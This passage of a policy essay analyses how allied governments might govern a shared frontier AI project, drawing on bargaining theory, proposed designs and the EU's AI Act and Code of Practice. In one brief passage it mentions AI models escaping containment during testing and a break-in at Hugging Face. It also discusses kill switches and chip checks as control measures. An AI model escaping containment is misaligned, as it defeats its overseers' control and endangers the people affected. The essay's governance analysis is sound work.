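Their hazards were also easier to measure. Engineers can record noise in decibels and compare it with a limit, and they know roughly what long exposure does to hearing. The chance of a debris puncture was disputed, but even that estimate came from established models of objects in orbit. Experts have no comparable agreement on how much help with a biological weapon from an AI model is too much, or on how to test for it. The Basel rules are closest to AI in this respect, and Basel members have had the most trouble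 applying a common number.

ASN also had a year to examine ITER's application, which would be too long for AI. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than quadruple in that time. A hold point for AI would therefore need a decision within weeks, from inspectors who had followed the model since the start of training. France had the further advantage that nobody could move the reactor. A frontier AI project could get around its host's inspectors by copying its model to a data centre in another partner's country within hours, unless the agreement applied the same rules at every site.

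Military rivalry was weaker in most of these cases. ITER's members promised to use its technology only for peaceful purposes, and the station's partners made a similar commitment. But governments might want a frontier model for cyberattacks or intelligence work, which would give them a reason to hide its abilities from one another. Even the ITER agreement does not require members to transfer technology against their own export controls (Article 20). A similar clause in a US-hosted AI project would let the US government use export controls against its partners, as it did with Fable 5.

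## Bargaining theory and the designs proposed for a shared project

A government that can build a frontier model alone, or cut off its partners with export controls, has less reason to accept their safety rules. Political scientists studied this kind of advantage in agreements on fishing, tariffs and banking long before anyone proposed a shared frontier project. Their theories help predict how strict such a project's rules would be, and can be applied to the designs researchers have since proposed.

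### The least enthusiastic party

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal set out the law of the least ambitious programme. It applies where an agreement needs the consent of every significant party and the parties judge the proposed rules only on their merits. In that case, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

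Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, identify three assumptions behind the law:

- States decide unanimously.
- Each state chooses according to the consequences it expects.
- Each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

Underdal knew that arguments, pressure or payments could sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In 1998 he also limited the law to parties the others cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it. In a shared frontier project, the United States might well be indispensable because of its chips and companies, but New Zealand would not be.

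Hovi and Sprinz agree that the law explains many weak treaties, but they point out that some international bodies decide by majority. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree unanimously to require catalytic converters in small cars, but they adopted an ambitious policy after switching to majority voting. Formal voting rules don't always show how governments decide, however. In a database of environmental agreements, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that governments used in practice. Allies that adopt majority voting may therefore seldom use it to overrule a reluctant partner.

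The law also assumes that each state acts alone if talks fail. Often an earlier agreement stays in force instead, and a unanimity requirement then makes it hard to change. In 1996 and 1997 the British government proposed limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice, but it could not persuade every member state, so the court kept its powers. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, requires two-thirds of the countries voting to agree both to ban trade in a species and to lift the ban, so just over a third can keep a ban in place.

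The starting rules of a shared project would therefore matter a great deal. If the founding agreement contained strict rules that the partners could relax only unanimously, the strictest partner could preserve them, as Euratom can at ITER. But a veto can also keep obsolete rules in place. A compute threshold that made sense in 2027 might cover the wrong models by 2029, and a partner that benefited from it could block an update.

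### An illustration on a scale of 0 to 10

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU must choose one safety standard for their project, from 0 (no common rules) to 10 (the strictest imaginable). The United States prefers 3, the United Kingdom 5 and the EU 8. Each partner loses one point for every step between the chosen standard and the one it prefers. With a standard of 6, the United States would lose 3 points, the United Kingdom 1 and the EU 2.

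If the talks fail and the result is 0, the United States loses 3 points. It would accept any standard above 0 and below 6, because it would then lose fewer than 3 points. The other two would also prefer any standard in that range to no deal. The result depends on how the decision is made and on what the United States can do without the other two.

| How the partners decide | If there is no deal | Standard |
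|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, one point at a time | No common rules (0) | 3 |
| Unanimity, with one final offer from the EU | No common rules (0) | Just under 6 |
| Unanimity | The United States goes alone at 3 | 3, unless the others compensate it |
| Majority, with one vote each | No common rules (0) | 5 |
| Majority, with most votes held by the United States | No common rules (0) | 3 |

In the step-by-step procedure, the partners agree on 1, then 2, then 3, and keep each step. The United States then vetoes 4 because 3 is its ideal, so the partners stop at 3, which is Underdal's result.

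A final offer takes away the option of stopping at 3. The United States has to choose between 5.9 and 0, and it slightly prefers 5.9. But the EU would have to convince Washington that it would walk away. If the Americans proposed 5 instead, the EU would much rather accept than end up with 0. The threat would be easier to believe if the European Parliament had to approve the agreement and had already ruled out anything weaker.

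The order of votes can have a similar effect. Suppose the partners vote on two proposals, 3 and 5, and each needs unanimous approval to pass. If they vote on 5 first, the United States vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 3 rather than get nothing. If they vote on 3 first, the EU vetoes it and the United States accepts 5. In both cases the last proposal wins, so whoever sets the agenda has considerable power.

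If the United States can build its own frontier model under its preferred rules, it loses nothing if talks fail, so it will accept rules stricter than 3 only if compensated. In a move from 3 to 5, the United States loses 2 points and the other two partners gain 2 each. Together they could give the United States money, chips or electricity worth 2 points and still come out ahead. In a move from 5 to 6, the EU would gain 1 point and the other two would lose 1 each, so the EU could not compensate both without giving up more than it gained. These sums assume that a point is worth the same to every government, which real negotiators would dispute.

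With one vote each, the partners choose 5. The United Kingdom and the EU prefer it to 3, and the United Kingdom and the United States prefer it to 8. But the vote binds the United States only while it stays in the project. If it could go alone at 3, it would leave unless membership were worth at least 2 points to it in other ways.

The partner that wants the least regulation therefore does not automatically set the standard, but it can if it has a veto over every step, a majority of the votes or a good alternative outside the project. Real partners would also bargain over several subjects at once. For example, the EU might give way on manipulation in return for a stricter American position on incident reports.

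### Why good compliance can mislead

Partners also have to keep the agreement after they sign it. By the early 1990s, several scholars had found that states comply with most treaties even when they face little threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on unclear wording, limited capacity or social and economic change. They recommended openness, technical help and better ways to settle disputes.

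Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but explained it differently. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose ones that require little of them, so complying takes little effort.

They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In the illustration, a standard of 3 has no depth for the United States if it would have followed that standard anyway. Perfect American compliance would then be no evidence that the agreement had made anyone safer.

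Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with 100% tariffs and agree to equal cuts. A country that cheats gains until the other raises its own tariffs in response. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of high tariffs forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

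The same logic applies to a shared project. Suppose a partner gains 4 points at once by breaking the rules, and the others then exclude it from benefits worth 1 point a month. Each month's delay makes a benefit worth 5% less. Exclusion for T months, starting next month, costs the offender

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T = 19 × (1 − 0.95^T) points.

An excluded partner loses about 3.5 points over four months and about 4.3 over five, so the partners must threaten at least five months of exclusion. The loss can never exceed 19 points, however long the exclusion lasts. If breaking the rules gained a partner 20 points, even permanent exclusion would not deter it.

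A partner that secretly trained a far better model than anyone else's could gain so much that threats of later punishment might not deter it. The partners would then need controls that work before the cheater benefits, such as on-site inspectors or a way to switch off the chips.

The historical evidence is mixed. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 would have let each superpower's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%, so it was easy to keep. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to authorise retaliation against offenders. But Downs and colleagues concede that several arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although the collapse of the Soviet Union makes those treaties hard to interpret.

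Later events have been less kind to their view of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. They judged it shallow, but governments later tightened it until it had phased out nearly all of these chemicals. However, the protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so its success is partly evidence for enforcement.

One possible remedy is to leave out states that would often need to break the rules. The remaining members could then agree on stricter rules and enforce them. Downs and colleagues admit they do not know how often governments have to choose between a large membership and a deep agreement.

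### Standards set by dominant powers

Reluctant states have a veto under Underdal's law, but a powerful state can sometimes leave the others little choice. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that most financial rules converged this way in the 1980s and 1990s. The United States and the United Kingdom had the dominant financial centres, and the American market was so large that its regulators could act without waiting for anyone else.

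In her theory, what happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rule and whether their refusal would harm the dominant centre. If they gain by copying it, the rule can spread through the market with little political pressure. If they would gain by keeping looser rules, and this would harm the dominant centre, the centre puts pressure on them and may create an international body to help.

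Daniel Drezner applies similar reasoning to regulation in general. In *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (2005), he uses a simple coordination model to argue that great powers are the most important influence on how far national policies converge. In a Cato Unbound essay (2007) on his later book, he names the United States and the EU as the great powers of regulation because of their large markets. He argues that effective global rules require only that these two agree.

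The United States and the EU agree on common rules when the benefits exceed the adjustment costs, meaning the costs to domestic groups of changing the rules they are used to. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both wanted stricter financial rules and worked through small clubs in which developing countries could not block them. On genetically modified crops, farmers, biotechnology companies and consumers had too much at stake in the existing rules, so the two powers kept rival standards and the rest of the world split between them.

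Both theories therefore allow for strict common rules. Simmons takes the dominant country's choice as given, so the common standard is as strict as that country's domestic politics make it. If she is right, a new frontier AI law passed by Congress could do more for the allies' common standard than another round of negotiations between them.

In AI, power comes from chips as well as markets. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. By Simmons' reasoning, the United States could set the terms for any project that needed its chips. The EU's large market would give it much less influence if the project sold nothing.

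Drezner's critics doubted that two powers could keep writing the rules. Ann Florini argued in a 2007 reply for Cato Unbound that China, India and probably other emerging economies would have to take part in decisions, and that governments were no longer the only regulators. A review published by the Carnegie Council also described his two-power world as impermanent. China's progress in AI supports the critics' view, because a deal between Washington and Brussels would not bind Chinese developers. Such a deal could still settle the rules for a project limited to allies.

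### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, based the structure of his design on Intelsat. Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on investment, and the American member, Comsat, started with about 61%. On important matters it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40%. The partners had accepted American control to get the satellites launched, then negotiated to reduce it.

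MacAskill's draft treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But a country that controlled AGI might be much less willing to give up votes than one that led in satellites.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that kept to the project's limits would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which principles the developers must build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

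The two-thirds rule might protect the partners less than it appears to. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just above two-thirds. The only check on Washington would then be the requirement that six founders agree. The draft treaty in the appendix to the Forethought note omits that requirement and would let members adopt the project's safety policy by two-thirds of the votes alone.

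The draft's list of major decisions also omits starting or stopping a training run, so the United States would decide unless the safety policy provided otherwise. The main text of the note adds two physical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and it would take six of them together to unlock the weights. MacAskill intends these safeguards mainly to prevent an American takeover, but they could also enforce safety rules before a violation benefited the violator.

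The draft treaty does not mention the switches, so the partners would still have to agree on who could use them. If any founder could use them alone, Germany could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also stop a safe one to win an argument about money. Requiring two founders to agree would reduce the risk of such misuse.

In the illustration, ordinary decisions would produce a standard of 3. The safety policy could be stricter, but the United States could veto it because it held more than a third of the votes. It would accept a stricter policy only if it needed its partners. MacAskill lists several reasons it might, including their money, their researchers and their place in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If going alone without such supplies left the United States 2 points worse off, it would accept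 any standard below 5.

The countries that make such equipment could threaten to withhold it or sell it to China. MacAskill admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Selling the equipment to China would also endanger the seller, so Washington might not believe that threat.

### Certified regulators and access to chips

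Belfield proposes building up to a joint project through national regulation. Companies would first have to notify their government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval, as they do for rocket launches. Regulators could halt a run that broke the rules and might also decide whether to authorise a model's release. An international agency would certify each country's system, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and companies would then train frontier models together, beginning with a pilot project.

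He describes a proposal to detect secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an undeclared run. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

Chips are a convenient point of control because few companies can make them. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if developers could train frontier models without huge concentrations of chips.

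American policy has since moved away from the plan. Since Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting and safety tests, the United States has had no binding federal system to certify. The United States could still use its chips to make its allies meet a standard of 3, but they would find it much harder to make it accept a standard of 5 unless the countries that supply its chip industry acted together.

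*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed certification without a joint laboratory. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, not individual companies or models. National regulators would apply the standards and could use their own laws to stop training. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries.

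This would be a common minimum with a penalty attached, as Downs and colleagues recommend for deep agreements. The penalty would work best against small economies, since a ban on American products would also hurt the countries that imposed it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a project run for defence ministries could fall outside it.

### A consortium of bridge powers

Abecassis and colleagues would leave both the United States and China out of the shared project. Their "bridge powers" are countries with considerable AI talent and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier on their own. They project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable.

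The group would start far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025 the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. The blueprint relies on planned European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each. It also aims to attract researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited in the field come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those 87 have moved to California and may not want to leave.

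In the illustration, a project with only the United Kingdom and the EU would have a stricter standard. Step-by-step unanimity would stop at the British ideal of 5. If Britain's alternative were to join an American project at 3, which is 2 points from its ideal, it would accept a final offer from the EU of just under 7, which is slightly closer. Leaving out the most reluctant partner would therefore deepen the agreement, but the project would lose most of its computing power.

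Abecassis and colleagues do not explain who would apply that standard. They recommend oversight by the member states, managers who are free to run the project, and decisions without long searches for consensus. But they do not specify a voting rule, a body to write or enforce the safety rules, or anyone with the power to stop training. They expect a reputation for responsible development to attract researchers who distrust companies. That would give managers a reason to be careful, but a researcher who thought a training run was too dangerous could only complain or resign.

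The blueprint also accepts that, in practice, the project would need American chips. The US government could therefore put conditions on the project's work without having a vote.

### One laboratory for everyone

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and stop anyone else from developing advanced AI, while companies could still build narrower systems.

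The ban would matter more than the voting rule. If the United States could not run a frontier project alone, it would again have to compare a common standard with having no project, and it might accept a standard well above 3. But it would first have to sign the ban, and a country that leads the field has little reason to give up its best alternative. The ban would also leave no other laboratory with enough experience to check MAGIC's work.

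Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, outlined a "CERN for AI" in December 2024. Many countries and companies would pool resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. He left the details of membership and governance to later negotiations. If the partners copied CERN's rule of one vote per state, the standard in the illustration would be 5, provided that the United States gained enough from membership to stay.

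| Design | Members | Votes | Who writes and enforces the safety rules | Who can stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders, including the United States; others can invest | US 52%, other founders 15% | Members vote on a safety policy and its enforcement | The United States in most cases; founders through kill switches |
| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | US-led | National regulators, certified by an international agency | National regulators |
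| Trager and colleagues | Countries that seek certification; no joint laboratory | Member states | International minimum standards; national regulators | National regulators |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Member states | The consortium; members enforce the ban on outsiders | The consortium |
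| Brundage | Countries and companies that pool resources | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated |

### Whether limits should come first

A serious objection to any joint laboratory is that governments should first agree on limits to frontier AI, because without them the laboratory could be just one more competitor. MacAskill's plan for Forethought would fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks the power to slow down later would justify this. If the partners never got that power, they would have increased the danger they set out to reduce.

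Timing also affects the bargaining. Before the project starts, the host needs its partners' money, chips and researchers. Once the partners have installed their chips in its data centres and shared what they know, the host may be able to continue without them. In the illustration, the United States could move from accepting anything below 6 to refusing anything above 3. Drezner's argument about adjustment costs in Cato Unbound also suggests that new limits would be harder to agree on once the project is running, because many people in a project with thousands of employees and suppliers would have a reason to oppose them.

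The best reply to proposals for limits alone is that they offer little to a country that expects to win the race, whereas a share in a joint model gives it something in return. Under both MacAskill's plan and MAGIC, members restrict their own training and receive benefits from the common project. A treaty that only set limits might also be shallow, with a compute threshold so high that nobody had planned to cross it.

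The partners could answer much of the objection by putting the limits and the laboratory in one agreement, under which inspectors would start work and the limits would apply before any partner handed over chips or money. A partner that disliked the safety rules would then have to say so while the others could still refuse to contribute.

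## How companies and regulators have acted under diverging rules

Frontier developers already work under European law, American state laws and British testing agreements at the same time. Their behaviour since 2025 is therefore a rough test of whether strict rules spread to places that never passed them, or whether competition weakens them.

### When one product is cheaper than two

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can shape companies' conduct worldwide, even where no other government adopts them. A company has to follow a large, strict market's rules to sell there, and if making one product is cheaper than making two, it follows those rules everywhere. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, says multinationals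 often found it more efficient to apply GDPR-style standards throughout their business than to manage different privacy rules in each country.

Suppose a developer can earn a profit of 400 in the EU before paying for compliance. Following EU rules everywhere would cost 100, and making a separate European version would cost 150. The table shows what the developer would have left in three cases.

| Case | Same rules everywhere | Separate European version | Leave the EU | Best choice |
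|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU profit is 400 | 300 | 250 | 0 | Same rules everywhere |
| EU profit is 80 | −20 | −70 | 0 | Leave |
| EU profit is 400, but EU rules also cost 70 in lost sales elsewhere | 230 | 250 | 0 | Separate version |

In the third case, following EU rules everywhere might delay the American release by a few weeks, and some customers would buy from a competitor. So the company keeps selling in Europe but follows the strict rules only there.

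The large American developers probably have far too much business in the EU to leave over its rules. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the Code, and described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers.

### Duties that are hard to keep in one market

A developer can easily confine some safeguards to Europe, for example by switching on a filter for users in Lyon but not for users in Texas. Duties that apply during training are harder to confine because both groups use the same underlying model. If Heron's developer tests the unfinished model for hacking skills to satisfy the Code, it has also tested the model that Americans will use. Protecting the model's weights from theft also covers both groups. To confine these duties to Europe, the developer would have to pay for a second training run.

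The decision that follows a test is easier to limit to one market. If Heron turned out to be dangerous, its developer could keep it out of the EU and still sell it in the United States. European rules may therefore do more to spread knowledge of a model's dangers than to limit its use outside Europe. Keeping the model out of the EU would also give Europeans only limited protection, since a criminal with access to it elsewhere could still attack a hospital in Lyon.

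This commercial pressure does not apply to a model that nobody sells. The model earns no profit in Europe, so any compliance cost is a reason to keep it off the market there. A company that joined a shared project might still run its usual tests, because its engineers already had the software and were used to running them. But the partners could drop those tests without losing any customers.

The summer's escapes forced the Commission to take a position on models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Even on the official's broader reading, a project could keep a secret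 model outside the Act as long as its containment worked, so the Commission could act only after containment had failed.

### Who signed the Code

The companies' signatures are the easiest evidence to check. As of September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
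| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

Kroet (2025) reported that the first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies. The best-known American signatories have all stayed, so the departures were probably smaller firms. The total also overstates support for the frontier duties, because the European Commission lets companies sign the safety chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk and don't plan to build one.

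Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) explains that a company that declines gives up the legal certainty of signing.

xAI's choice is surprising at first, because the safety chapter asks the most of a frontier developer. The company supported that chapter but objected to other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules. It must now show the Commission by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. For xAI, at least, safety rules were not the main obstacle.

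Meta refused the whole Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Meta had not changed its mind by October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But it has not withdrawn from Europe. The Dutch company Nebius hosts Meta's new open-weight model. In August Meta also accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*), so it seems to judge each code by the burden it would impose.

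### One set of documents for several laws

If the Brussels effect works for frontier safety, developers should be writing one set of policies for several jurisdictions. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework describes how it evaluates and manages serious risks, and its newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", including the Code. The plural "requirements" suggests that OpenAI also has the American state laws in mind, though its guidance page, *EU AI Act*, names only the European rules when describing the framework. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its older, voluntary safety policy.

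On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how it had aligned its work with the EU's rules. The account lists tests before release, published reports on major models, outside experts who look for weaknesses, and cooperation with CAISI and AISI. It also describes work with European cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, to whom OpenAI has offered its most advanced cyber models since May.

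The account shows which documents OpenAI considers relevant to the Code, but it gives no test results that an outsider could check. It does not discuss copyright, although OpenAI also signed the Code's copyright chapter. It also does not mention the break-in at Hugging Face, for which OpenAI had accepted responsibility ten days earlier.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that EU rules will spread only if following them costs less than satisfying each regulator separately. Without a common format, a company might have to prepare five different sets of documents about the same model. He proposes a standard summary that would state which version the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evaluation met its own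 standard without commissioning another.

Christoph's proposal would let countries keep different safety limits, so it would require less of governments than a common law would. But he acknowledges that the argument is weaker for countries with AI ambitions of their own, which might pay more for a national system to build local expertise. Those are also the countries most likely to join a shared frontier project.

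### What companies would have done anyway

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the public disclosures of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, most commonly in the United States, according to the Brussels Times. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes nearly half as having "no legal obligation" to follow the Act. A foreign headquarters doesn't establish that, because an American company that sells an AI system in France can have duties under the Act. A company can also cite a law in its annual report without changing its practices.

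Many frontier developers were already doing some of what the Code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing policies and practices. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. These passages were evidence of precedent, not proof of compliance, and the companies might have committed to much less than the Code requires. Even so, a company that follows the Code today may be doing largely what it did before.

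Comparing signatories with Meta would not settle the question either. The AI Act applies to both, and Meta published its own framework for dangerous capabilities in February 2025, months before it refused to sign the Code. The Seoul commitments, worried customers and fear of bad publicity have also pushed companies to test more over the same years, and nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without the Act.

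New duties would provide better evidence of the Code's effect. Few companies would routinely have given a European regulator an unredacted safety report, or told it about a serious breach within five days, without a rule requiring it. If companies began doing these things when the Code took effect, the Code is probably much of the reason. But most of this evidence is in confidential files at the AI Office.

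Outsiders can check whether a company has published the required summary of its training content. Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent letters about missing summaries in August, so compliance appears to have been patchy, though some of the companies may have been relying on the extra time the Act allows for older models.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

If companies can split or leave markets, governments may relax their rules to keep them. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the new dates are these:

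| Duties | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The law's preamble cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also weakened the duty to train staff in AI. Companies must take measures that support a sufficient level of knowledge, but they no longer have to ensure it.

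The amendments left the main frontier duties in place. They skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so they do not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold, the duty to notify the Commission and the four duties for models with systemic risk. A small change to Article 56 removed the Commission's option to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the Union. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also concludes that the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

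In some respects the Omnibus made the law stricter. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also put the AI Office in charge of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and let officials carry out inspections at the company's premises in the EU. It promised the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

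The EU therefore delayed the rules that would have burdened thousands of ordinary businesses, many of them European, and kept those that apply to a few mostly American developers. Pressure from European industry could explain this. In July 2025, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's economy had also criticised burdensome technology rules, including the AI Act.

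### Pressure from Washington

The US government wanted changes too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangle" it. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission in August of forcing American companies to sign the Code. After that summer's EU-US trade deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not rule out more talks about what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies".

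The threats became more specific in late 2025. In November Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States because of his role in regulating online platforms.

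Most of these disputes concerned social media, competition law and digital taxes, so they are weak evidence about frontier safety. Whether they contributed to the Omnibus is also unclear. The Commission proposed it five days before Lutnick's November visit to Brussels, but American officials had already been complaining for months. European companies also wanted a delay.

Despite American pressure, the Commission sent formal questions to American developers once its powers began in August 2026. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than that suggests. Fear of new tariffs could still have led officials to decide against an investigation. They would have had no reason to announce such a decision, and the public could not have distinguished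 it from ordinary caution.

### Late releases in Europe

Developers can also respond to strict rules by releasing products late in Europe or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, once it had dealt with questions from the Irish privacy regulator. A year later, Meta said it would not release its next Llama model for text and images in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Apple delayed several AI features there in 2024 and blamed a competition law.

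All three decisions came before the frontier duties applied and mainly concerned privacy and competition. They show that companies will treat Europe separately when a product can wait, as in the third row of the first table, but they do not show that safety tests lead companies to withhold models. The limited access to Mythos in 2026 is not good evidence of that either, because Anthropic also restricted the model outside Europe and the US government controlled foreign access to it for part of June.

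### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is better evidence of erosion, though competition between companies probably explains it more than competition between governments does. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that pledge in the February version. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

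The change came during the year when the Code's duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Earlier enforcement might have made no difference, because the Code lets a developer revise its framework if it records its reasons. California's law also allows revisions, but a large developer must publish a significant change and its justification within 30 days. A company can still drop a promise under either set of rules, though both make it harder to do so quietly.

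A hypothetical case with two developers of similar models shows why such a pledge is hard to keep. Each values the safety improvement from a six-month pause at 50. If both pause, neither falls behind, and each loses 20 from the delay. If only one pauses, it loses 100 because its customers and researchers move to the other. Each would therefore gain a net 30 from a rule that bound both, but lose a net 50 by pausing alone.

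Virkkunen described similar pressure in October, saying that global competition was hard and that some companies might release products without enough testing, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She suspected that some of the industry's warnings about its own products were marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it.

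### What developers asked for in late 2026

By then, two leading developers had asked for common rules. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. A national law would also bind its American competitors, which would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone. It could also replace stricter state laws, depending on how Congress dealt with preemption. OpenAI may therefore have wanted stricter rules overall, or just simpler ones.

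Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. The first was to place outside evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. The second was for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI progress, and the third was global cooperation. The second step addresses the problem that the February change had exposed, because a company worried about its lead can slow down more safely if its competitors do too.

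Coordination among companies has weaknesses that a law would not have. It carries the antitrust risk that the White House Accord also raised, and the Accord did not require any company to slow down. A developer outside the group could use the pause to catch up, and so could a government laboratory unless its government accepted the same limits.

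## What allied governments have signed together

Governments were negotiating common rules for frontier AI long before OpenAI and Anthropic asked for them. The law of the least ambitious programme predicts that the partner that wants the least regulation sets the standard. If so, agreements with many signatories should require less than agreements with few. Seven texts signed since 2023 allow a rough check of this.

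| Text | Signatories | Most demanding promise | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | The G7 governments and the EU | Ask developers to test models throughout their life, partly with outside testers, and reduce the risks they find | Voluntary company reports since 2025 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Develop national policies on testing and transparency, and support a research network | None | None |
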